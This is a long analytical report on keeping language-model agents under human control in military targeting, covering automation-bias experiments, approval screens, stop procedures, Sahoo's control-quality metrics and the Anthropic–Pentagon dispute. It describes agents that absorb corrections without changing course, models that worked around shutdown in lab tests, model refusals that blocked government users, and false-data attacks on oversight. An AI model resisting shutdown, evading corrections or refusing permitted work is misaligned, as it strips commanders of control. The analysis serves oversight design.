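The first study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

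People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Harder pictures raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. These figures measure reliance on the advice, including cases where following it was correct.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier pictures, where a careful person could work out the right answer. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group.

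Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For an approver, the more useful figure is how often people follow the AI when it is wrong. After adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets do so 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

Training may explain some of the gap, because all cadets learn about working with AI, but the experiment can't establish this. The cadets were volunteers, and the public took the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Knowing more about AI did not predict fewer mistakes once the analysis controlled for whether someone was a cadet.

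People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, so the cadets, who were better at resisting bad advice, were hardly better at accepting good advice. Both figures are probably too high. The 516 cadet trials roughly match the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (5 rounds × 236 cadets × 4/9 ≈ 524), so they seem to include cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

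The cadets' 8 percent is probably too optimistic for the headquarters, where the officer has a harder job. The officer sees the agent's label first, whereas the cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice. The officer also gets only the evidence the agent selects, while the cadets had all of it in one picture. And the experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Missing the farm trucks would be such an error.

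Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still in testing. The comparable public sample hardly reacted to this information. It therefore seems worth using the approval screen to show trained approvers how well the agent has done in similar conditions, such as under tree cover. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that the most effective designs make users verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

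A better agent can make the approver's job harder. An earlier review, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. One possible reason is that most objections to an accurate agent can be mistaken. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposed labels are wrong, and an approver catches 92 of them but also rejects 5 percent of the good labels. Of the 587 rejections, 495 are mistaken. An approver who keeps hearing that the agent was right will probably object less.

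The British ethics panel asked in 2025 what training would enable a person to disagree with an agent and called for defence-specific tests of people and machines working together. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly argues that current model tests show little about how people use AI under time pressure in a military hierarchy.

The headquarters could collect some of this evidence itself by mixing files with known mistakes into the approver's queue. If 2 percent of the 240 files in an eight-hour shift were planted, the approver would get about five. Software would have to remove the planted files before they reached the targeting staff. The headquarters could also have approvers enter their own label before they see the agent's, as in the experiments.

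### Davidovic's argument that approval comes too late

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that better screens and training cannot solve the problem for language-model agents that combine battlefield data, analyse intelligence or manage a battle where people may be killed. Davidovic claims that four features that make these agents useful also leave later human judgment with little substance.

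| Feature | Why it is useful | What people lose | At the river crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative | The agent can task sensors and decide when to ask for help | The choice of when a person decides | It takes a drone off the supply road without asking |
| Interpretation | It can make sense of messy and conflicting reports | The assessment of what the evidence means | It treats a report on two trucks as evidence about four other vehicles |
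| Goal-directedness | It breaks an order into smaller goals and reorders them as things change | Control over what the order means in practice | "Confirm the report" comes to include following vehicles |
| Dynamic memory | It uses past observations and decisions | Knowledge of the background to each decision | A note that a patrol is reliable makes it search less |

Davidovic describes the loss as a transfer of two kinds of authority. Normative authority is the right and power to make choices that matter morally or legally. Epistemic authority is the right and duty to form well-founded beliefs. An agent that decides when it has enough evidence takes over some of both. Even if programmers write a rule for when the agent must ask a person, the model may have to interpret that rule.

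Memory also makes an agent harder to check. The agent may treat two situations differently even though they look the same to the officer, who then can't easily tell whether the difference is a mistake or is based on relevant information in the agent's memory.

Governments and scholars disagree about why they want people involved. Some care most about safety, others about responsibility, human dignity or stable institutions. Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, human judgment must form a key part of the explanation and justification of the outcome, a standard that should suit all of them. But the selection and combination of data is often the main reason forces strike one target and not another. If an agent selects and combines the data, Davidovic concludes, human judgment in that part of the process no longer meets the standard.

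Davidovic considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgment when they develop and test the agent, and international drafts already accept some control before deployment. Davidovic agrees that a person doesn't have to decide at every step. But once the agent has divided an order into smaller goals and revised them based on its memory, neither the developer's intent nor the commander's explains the particular result.

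Another objection is that people could oversee the agent while it works. Davidovic accepts that true oversight would satisfy at least some of those who call for human judgment, but thinks people could not provide it unaided because there is too much data and the model's behaviour varies. Other AI systems would have to monitor the agent and interpret its behaviour. The person would then be judging whether the monitoring works rather than whether four vehicles are army trucks. Davidovic leaves open whether that kind of oversight is enough.

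The last objection is that a person still makes the final decision on a strike. Davidovic replies with the case of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the accused was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that provides an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the officer's choice of evidence is the main explanation for the wrongful charge.

Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* that human agency can't depend only on the last stage of a targeting decision. Guidance from the Royal Australian Air Force warns that AI can filter options before leaders decide, leaving them to approve outcomes they never really examined.

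Davidovic considers a ban on using these agents to combine data and manage battles, but rejects it as unrealistic because armed forces and companies are already building and buying them. The evidence includes a $100 million Defense Innovation Unit prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. This judgment is political, and Davidovic doesn't settle whether a ban would be right in an ideal world.

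Davidovic instead recommends relying less on human approval as the main safeguard, since it can become "window-dressing" and distract from protections that work. Alternatives include testing people and agents together, and using guardrails that don't rely on a language model to interpret them. Where people keep a role, policymakers should limit how far human judgment can be from the outcome, based on what they want that judgment to achieve.

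The argument is conceptual and has no experiments. Its main example is a hypothetical version of Lattice, the defence company Anduril's command system. Davidovic notes that there is no public evidence that the real Lattice is built around a language-model agent. The argument's practical importance depends on how much of the evidence an agent selects and how much of it a person can still check.

### Commanding agents, and the cost of waiting

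Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, thinks commanders should treat agents as subordinates. American officers learn mission command, a style of leadership in which a commander explains the intent and subordinates work out how to achieve it, even when out of contact. Commanders want good subordinates to take initiative and interpret their intent, so on this view those behaviors are no reason to keep an agent out of the work.

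Nichols proposes that units certify agents on specific mission tasks rather than trust them automatically. Each pilot unit would have ten people, including a lawyer and a technical certifying officer. The pilots would start with intelligence and cyber operations and "hold the line before kinetic force". The practical evidence is thin. It comes from agents that Nichols runs at home to buy computer hardware, and Nichols admits that this does not translate to combat.

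The comparison with subordinates raises a good question for Davidovic. Commanders have always relied on staff officers to choose which reports they see, so if filtering alone made later judgment empty, commanders would hardly ever have exercised judgment. Davidovic's minimum standard suggests an answer, since with a human staff some person's judgment still explains the result, even if it isn't the commander's. Nichols concedes that an agent cannot be answerable for its choices as a human subordinate can, and concludes that the commander must own all the risk. The commander then answers for a bad file, but there is still no human judgment in the choice of evidence.

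Nichols and Davidovic also disagree about where it is safe to begin. Nichols would start with intelligence partly because it is further from the use of force, while Davidovic thinks intelligence is where people lose the judgment that matters.

Others worry more about delay. According to ABC 17 News, commanders describe combat decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and those who complete it fastest have an advantage. Joseph Votel, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it processes large amounts of data much faster than people. Kahn and colleagues cite an Army corps that used the Maven Smart System and about 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000.

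Slow approval can lead to deaths as well as missed opportunities. If the vehicles at the crossing are an enemy column, a friendly company on the road needs to know at once. During the 196-second wait calculated above, a truck travelling at 40 km/h would cover about 2 km.

But faster is not always better. Researchers at the Institute for National Strategic Studies argue that commanders are valuable partly because they can change the pace, whereas opposing autonomous systems could react to each other until people lose control. The Modern War Institute argues that commanders need assurance to make use of speed, because they will not confidently use an autonomous system whose actions they can't bound. *Synthesized Command & Control* proposes building the commander's intent and constraints into the system so that they apply continuously, instead of depending on occasional human intervention.

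David Deptula, a retired general also quoted by Task & Purpose, draws the line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The river-crossing agent is on the support side. Davidovic's argument is a reason to doubt that this line is enough, because a system that chooses all the evidence could largely determine the decision it supports.

### Where approval would help at the river crossing

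Davidovic is right about the finished file. By call 20, the evidence looks consistent, and the officer would have to redo much of the agent's work to find the mistake. If each of the 12 searches returned ten records, reading all 120 at 30 seconds each would take an hour.

At call 15, however, an officer could probably have caught the mistake in under a minute. The vehicle recognition result that the agent cited listed the type of the four remaining vehicles as unknown. An officer who saw that next to the proposed "confirmed" label would have good reason to refuse. Human judgment would then explain the outcome, which would meet Davidovic's own standard even though an agent collected the evidence.

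This depends on the screen showing the source's original words, because a summary such as "both sources indicate military trucks" would hide the problem. The officer should also see how many search results never reached the model and be able to open them. Ordinary software can display this without using the model.

An approval screen cannot show the results of a search the agent never made. If the note about farm trucks had been in a database the agent did not search, an officer at call 15 would not have known it existed. Davidovic's argument holds here, and more approval would not help. It would be better to have ordinary software run a fixed set of searches for civilian activity near every proposed target and attach all the results. This would be the kind of guardrail Davidovic recommends, because the model would have no control over the searches or the attached results.

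A sensible arrangement for the headquarters would combine several of the options:

- The intelligence officer approves the limits of the task at the start.
- The agent may use drones that have no current task. If it wants one that is watching something, the officer who allocates surveillance decides.
- The agent may write "probable" without approval, and the mark expires after a set time.
- "Confirmed" needs an intelligence officer, who enters their own label before seeing the agent's.
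- The targeting staff receive the file with the original sources and a list of everything the agent has changed.

An irreversibility budget could trigger further approvals when many small actions add up.

Suppose one chain in three leads to a proposed "confirmed" label. One officer would then have ten such decisions an hour, or six minutes for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, the queueing formula gives an average wait of another three minutes before the check begins. The map would show "probable" in the meantime, so friendly units would already have a warning. If the officer never answers, the label should stay "probable", because silence must not count as approval.

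This arrangement works because a headquarters can tolerate a "probable" label for six minutes. It would not suit a system that has to respond to an incoming missile in seconds, where people have to make the important choices beforehand. It would also be harder to staff if the agent handled 300 reports an hour instead of 30. The headquarters would then have to add approvers, accept fewer confirmed labels, or acknowledge that nobody is really checking them.

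### The school strike in Minab

The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, has become the main public case in the debate over whether AI makes targeting too fast for people to check. Much about the strike is still disputed, and no published evidence shows that an AI agent caused it.

At least one US missile hit a primary school in the town on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, as the Associated Press (2026) reported after reconstructing the attack. A preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The death toll is less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Iranian state media put it at 182, including 168 children, while a UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to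 believe the strike was a war crime.

The Pentagon had not published its investigation as of 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). US Central Command, which ran the campaign, received the findings in April, and an official told KEYT that further review followed because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said that the Pentagon planned to hold the report until after the November elections. Most accounts of the cause therefore depend on unnamed officials.

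Those accounts largely agree that the intelligence was out of date. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the site had changed but the military had not updated its records to match. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* notes that intelligence officers are supposed to check older target data against newer imagery.

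Reports differ on why that check failed. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but nobody involved in the strike saw the note because the computer systems were not connected. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings built into the targeting platform to verify old intelligence again. Both accounts could be true, since the platform might have warned that a record was old without showing what the analyst had written.

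AI's role is the most disputed part. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Bloomberg's sources also listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, retells that investigation. Its headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has published no such finding and AI was only one of the four factors.

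Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision, which would fit the stated policy. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!

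Reports also conflict over the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that worked with Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Neither account establishes that Claude chose the school or was running as an agent.

The case is stronger evidence about human checking than about AI agents. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although many people would have worked in parallel, and the time they spent on each target is not public. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough when AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

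The two explanations for the failed check call for different remedies. If nobody could see the 2019 note, the military needed to connect its databases, and a slower approval on the same screen might not have helped. If people saw the warnings and dismissed them, the military needed a warning that was harder to dismiss. A headquarters that uses the river-crossing agent should prepare for both possibilities. Its software should search every connected database for notes on a site and block any target whose record is too old until someone attaches a newer picture. The person asking for the strike should not be able to lift that block alone.

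## Stopping, correcting and recovering

An approval point only helps with mistakes that someone anticipated when deciding where to put it. To deal with other mistakes, the headquarters has to be able to stop the river-crossing agent partway through a task and correct what it has already done.

The governable principle does not define "disengage" or "deactivate". For a missile still on its launcher, the two mean much the same thing. Deactivating an agent is as easy as closing a program, but disengaging it from its task is harder because it may already have drones in the air, jobs waiting in other systems' queues and a second agent working for it.

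### A stop in seven steps

Suppose the officer who allocates surveillance gives the order to stop at 10:25, just after the agent re-tasks a drone for the third time (call 14). Drone D-1 is over the crossing, and the supply road it left has been unwatched for 21 minutes. D-2 is following the two vehicles that drove away. The map still shows six vehicles as "probable", although only four remain at the crossing. The model is already writing its next request, which would relabel those four "confirmed".

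1. *Halt new calls.* The software between the model and its tools refuses every further request in this chain. When the request to write "confirmed" arrives at 10:26, the software rejects it and records the refusal.
2. *Withdraw credentials.* An administrator cancels the agent's token, so that no tool accepts a request that arrives by another route. Some systems check only the expiry time written in a token and would keep accepting a cancelled one. The tools must therefore look up cancellations, or the tokens must last only a few minutes.
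3. *Cancel queued jobs.* The agent may have scheduled a picture search for 10:35 and sent the drone system a second leg for D-2's flight. Both would run without the agent, so the software finds them by their trace-id and cancels them.
4. *Reach subordinate agents.* If a second agent is searching the pictures, closing the first one does not end its loop. The software repeats the first three steps for the second agent and for any others that it has started.
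5. *Deal with actions under way.* D-2 is still flying, so a named officer takes control of it and decides where it goes.
6. *Undo what can be undone.* The officer sends D-1 back to the supply road. The software changes the map mark to "under review" and notifies every unit that opened it.
7. *Enter a safe state.* The agent has no working tools, a person controls both drones, and the map shows nothing from the agent as settled. The software keeps the model's full input for investigators and blocks a restart until an officer approves it.

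Software can carry out the first four steps within seconds of someone pressing a button, but the fifth and sixth need people. The officer should use their own account to take over the drones, because the second step cancels the agent's.

Physical recovery takes longer. If the supply road is 12 km away and D-1 flies at 60 km/h, the drone arrives at 10:37, after the road has gone unwatched for 33 minutes. Without the stop, the 30-minute limit on drone tasks would have sent D-1 back at 10:34, and the gap would have lasted 42 minutes.

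The map had no mark before call 10, so restoring it would delete the mark. That would remove a warning that may be partly right, which is why "under review" is the better label.

The stop should work even if the model ignores instructions, so none of the steps consists of telling it to stop, though the headquarters can still do so. In laboratory tests, models have usually complied with stop instructions, but some have worked around a shutdown, occasionally even after being explicitly told to allow it.

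### When stopping is dangerous

In the farm truck version of the example, the two vehicles that drove away were the army trucks. Sending D-2 after them was probably the most useful thing the agent did, and a stop that automatically recalled every drone would lose the trucks. The officer cannot know this at 10:25, which is a good reason for the fifth step to give a person control of the drone before anyone changes its course.

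A stop can also leave a job half finished. If the agent had planned to move D-1 off the supply road and then send another drone to replace it, a stop between the two calls would leave the road unwatched. An agent defending a network might be stopped after it has disconnected an infected server but before it has switched the server's users to a backup. A system that shoots down incoming missiles protects people only while it is running.

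The programme office should therefore decide in advance what each tool does when a stop arrives, and what it does when contact fails. For the river-crossing agent, the settings might be:

| Tool | When an officer orders a stop | When contact is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Database search | Cancel it | Let it end; start no new ones |
| Drone re-tasking | Continue the current leg until an officer takes over, then follow that officer's orders | Continue until the task expires, then return to the earlier task |
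| Shared map | Finish any edit that has begun, then label the agent's marks "under review" | Add nothing; let existing marks lapse |
| Messages | Hold unsent files; send a correction for any already delivered | Hold files, and check them again before sending |

### Losing contact

A stop order cannot reach a drone or an agent that is out of contact, so the lack of contact has to trigger the safe state. Expiry times do this by ending a task unless somebody renews it. If D-2 loses contact right after call 14, it follows the two vehicles until 10:55 and then returns to its earlier task. A five-minute limit would shorten the time without control, but somebody would have to renew the task 12 times an hour, and an enemy could make the drone leave by jamming it for five minutes.

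Sahoo proposes regular checkpoints between the agent and its operator. At each one, the agent summarises its beliefs, plan, commitments and intended next actions, and the operator confirms or corrects the summary. The agent calls an extra checkpoint when its situation changes a lot. If a checkpoint fails, or the operator cannot confirm the summary, the agent may take only "conservative, reversible actions" until contact resumes.

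"Reversible" is hard to apply here. In the irreversibility budget described earlier, a search scored 0 and a drone movement 0.2. If only actions that score 0 count as reversible, the agent is not allowed to send D-1 back to the supply road. If actions that score 0.2 also count, the agent can keep taking drones off other tasks. A short list of permitted recovery actions, such as returning a drone to its earlier task, would avoid the problem.

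### Measuring control before it is lost

Checkpoints are one part of Sahoo's framework, which treats human control as something that weakens gradually and that a commander can measure during a mission. The framework lists six ways an agent can escape control and gives each a measure from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

| Failure | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent takes an order to mean something else | The interpretive alignment score |
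| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but changes little | The correction ratio, divided by a target and capped at 1 |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's assessment | 1 minus the largest gap in confidence between agent and operator, as a share of the permitted gap |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small actions add up to something nobody can undo | The share of the irreversibility budget that remains |
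| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | 1 minus the time since the last checkpoint, as a share of the permitted time |
| Cascade severance | One faulty agent makes the others defensive until the operator loses the group | The share of agents that answer test orders correctly and behave as ordered |

Correction absorption is the failure that a stop procedure most needs to catch. Suppose the officer tells the agent to stop following the two vehicles with D-2. The agent recalls D-2 and sends D-1 after them instead, so it has obeyed the words of the order but the pursuit continues. Sahoo's correction ratio is:

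CIR = actual change in behaviour / intended change in behaviour

A ratio of 1 means the correction had its full effect. To enter service, an agent would need a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and at least 0.6 for moderate ones.

The result depends on which behaviour the tester measures. In the example, D-2's movements give a ratio of 1, while the time any drone spends following the vehicles gives 0. The ratio also compares distances without regard to direction, so a drone that flies 5 km south when told to fly 5 km north scores 1. Testers would need to measure movement towards the intended result.

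The control quality score is the lowest of the six measures:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Sahoo links it to five response levels:

| Score | Level | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Continue, with more checkpoints and test orders |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Reversible actions only; the irreversibility budget is frozen |
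| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Protect themselves and hold position; a person authorises each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down, as fixed in advance |

The test orders are small, harmless corrections, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly, and the agents must not be able to tell them apart from real orders. The tests rely on the assumption that an agent will begin to ignore minor corrections before it resists major ones, but an agent might well obey every trivial order and resist only the one that conflicts with its evidence.

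Software outside the agent is supposed to enforce the levels, but Sahoo specifies forced tool restrictions only below 0.4. If the restricted level relied on the agent's cooperation, it would work least well on an agent that had just resisted a correction.

When an agent holds on to a false belief, the operator can reset the agent. A partial reset returns the disputed assessments to neutral and rebuilds them from approved sources, and a full reset does the same for everything the agent believes. A language-model agent has no list of numerically scored beliefs to reset, so the nearest equivalent is probably to clear the model's input and notes of the bad report and everything derived from it, then restart the model. The operator can use the trace to find what to remove.

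### The eight-drone scenario

Sahoo illustrates the framework with the invented eight-drone mission mentioned earlier, which has a checkpoint every 15 minutes.

At minute 23 an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target nearby. Three drones accept it with high confidence, and the commander calls for more checkpoints and a test order for those three. At minute 28 the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the target area, which gives a correction ratio of 0.4.

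The score falls to 0.58, so all eight drones may take only reversible actions. At minute 33 the commander partially resets the resisting drone and warns the others about the false source. At minute 45 the drones pass a checkpoint and return to normal operations. An incident review is required because the score fell below 0.6.

| Measure | Minute 0 | Minute 23 | Minute 28 | Minute 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
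| Understanding of orders | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Effect of corrections | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Agreement of beliefs | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Budget remaining | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Freshness of checkpoint | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Coherence of the group | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Control quality score | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

### Checking the arithmetic

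Sahoo attributes the score's fall to 0.58 at minute 28 to the failed correction, but the correction measure is 0.67 at that point. The 0.58 comes from the gap in beliefs. If agreement of beliefs had been 0.70, the score would have been 0.67, and the drones would have stayed at elevated monitoring while one of them ignored more than half of an order.

The correction measure also seems to use different scales at different times. At minute 28, Sahoo divides the ratio of 0.4 by the target of 0.6 to get 0.67. The ratios at minutes 0 and 33, 0.92 and 0.88, appear in the table undivided, although dividing them by 0.6 would raise both to the maximum of 1. If the ratio were undivided throughout, the failed correction would set the score at minute 28 to 0.40, on the edge of minimal autonomy. The division also makes the commander's alert less sensitive. The dashboard raises the alert when the scaled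 measure drops below 0.6, which with a target of 0.6 means a ratio below 0.36, so a drone that carried out 40 percent of an order would not trigger it.

The group's coherence stays at 1.0 even though one drone in eight is not behaving as ordered. Under Sahoo's definition, coherence should be 7/8, or about 0.88. The score at minute 45 is also inconsistent with the earlier figures. It cannot exceed its lowest measure, yet it is 0.86 when only 0.71 of the budget remained at minute 33. The commander must have topped up the budget, which the framework allows but the scenario leaves out.

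A larger problem is that a minimum cannot show several measures declining together. The score would have been 0.58 even if the other five measures had been perfect, so it did not capture the combined effect of belief resistance and correction absorption, as Sahoo argues it did. The product of the six measures halved from 0.40 at minute 23 to 0.20 at minute 28, while the official score fell only from 0.64 to 0.58. A product is also flawed, because it treats the measures as independent and falls as designers add more of them. It would be simpler to show the commander the lowest measure and how many measures are getting worse.

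The levels also interfere with the irreversibility budget. With the illustrative budget of 2.0 used earlier, the river-crossing agent has spent 0.9 after its third drone re-tasking. The share remaining is 0.55, which puts the agent at restricted autonomy and freezes its budget, even if nothing has gone wrong. An agent can therefore use only about 40 percent of its budget before the restrictions start. To let the 20-call chain finish without restrictions, the commander would have to set a budget of 6.25 for actions that add up to 2.5.

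An enemy could also exploit the framework, in what Sahoo calls a "denial-of-governance" attack. False data could push the score down until the drones stop working, or make a reliable source look compromised so that a reset wipes out correct information. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret, varying them within approved limits and including such attacks in testing. These defences would also make the levels harder for commanders to predict.

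Sahoo reports no test on a real system and says all six measures still need calibration. The thresholds are therefore proposals, and nobody has shown that an agent at 0.58 is harder to control than one at 0.71. A headquarters could still adopt the parts that do not depend on the numbers, such as checkpoints, test orders and levels that software enforces. It could also measure the correction ratio in simulation by ordering the agent to change course partway through test tasks.

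### Who can stop the agent

Any officer whose unit the agent affects should be able to order a stop, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a late one. Restarting the agent should require more authority. The company that supplies the model may also be able to stop the agent, deliberately or not.

In NSPM-11, the White House tells national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies the exception for approval to disabling and degrading as well as to modifications, though the memo's grammar could also limit it to modifications. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*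 reads the clause as the *Fact Sheet* does and summarizes it as a ban on "kill switches".

As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. Breaking Defense reports that the waiver provision allows an exception for Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the NSA uses.

The clause prevents an agent from being cut off mid-mission, but it also prevents a vendor who discovers a dangerous fault from switching the model off. The contract should require the vendor to report such a fault at once to someone at the headquarters who can order a stop.

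### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clause followed a dispute over who controls Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

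Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. Anthropic also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth replied that no vendor should have a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*,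 Thayer (2026) makes the government's case by arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on its product. Thayer does not allege any plan to sabotage.

When Anthropic refused the department's final terms in February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The department acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached different results.

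On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under the narrower law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department has deployed it. The deployed model does not change, the department tests each replacement before approving it, and the two restrictions existed only in the contract.

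On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered the point about remote access by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions "trapped in amber". The majority also said that the law does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

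This second designation remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree.

The courts disagree less about the facts than the outcomes suggest. The California court considered whether a vendor can reach a model already in service, while the appeals court considered what a vendor can put into the next one. A programme office can deal with the risk to a model in service by running a fixed copy on government-controlled servers. The risk from the next model is harder to remove, because nearly every office that buys a commercial model depends on its vendor for new versions.

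An agent's training can also stop it when no one has decided to stop it. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once kept it from doing what government users asked. In one case in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

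If the river-crossing agent's model refused to continue after call 14, it would leave both drones away from their tasks and an outdated mark on the map, as a stop order would, but nobody would have started the recovery. The software should therefore run the same seven steps whenever a chain ends early, whether from an officer's order, a refusal or a crash. Before delivery, testers should also look for refusals and record how far into the task each one occurs.

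## Assigning responsibility and keeping safeguards working in service

After a stop or a bad file, someone has to explain what happened, fix it and prevent it from happening again. Finding the cause may involve tracing software and data from half a dozen organisations, each of which can blame another. The programme office should therefore decide who is responsible for what before the agent enters service.

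Cranefield and Oren write that once someone has given an account, the people entitled to it question and debate it, then reach a judgment. The judgment may bring a sanction, but it can also require correcting the error, paying compensation or changing procedures. Different parties may have to do each of these.

### Who answers for what

A workable rule is that each party answers for what it controls and could reasonably have known.

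| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, documentation and new versions | Behaviour that contradicts the documentation; changes made without notice |
| Integrator | The scaffolding, the checks and the connections to tools | Faults in that software; limits it did not disclose |
| Tool owner | A database, the map or the drone system | The tool's data and behaviour; warning users before either changes |
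| Programme office | Requirements, contract and testing | Gaps in the requirements; conditions nobody tested; what it told the commander |
| Commander | Whether and how the unit uses the agent | The risk that remains; the limits on the agent; enough trained staff |
| Operator | The instruction, and decisions at approval points | Staying within the approved use; acting on problems they could see |

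One organisation can have several of these roles. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) report in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that military units in Ukraine can buy directly from an online marketplace with more than 1,000 products. A unit that bought an agent this way would take on much of the programme office's job, probably without that office's testers or lawyers.

### Who answers for the farm trucks

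In the farm truck case, the agent labelled four vehicles "confirmed" using evidence about two others. Several faults contributed.

The integrator wrote the two-source check, which accepted evidence about the wrong vehicles, but the check met the programme office's requirement. The office is therefore responsible for this fault and has to rewrite the requirement.

The integrator's software imposed the ten-record limit that kept the note about market days from the model. But if the integrator disclosed the limit, the office should have seen the danger and shares the responsibility. The database's owner, whose software ranked the note twelfth, bears little responsibility unless it changed the ranking without telling anyone.

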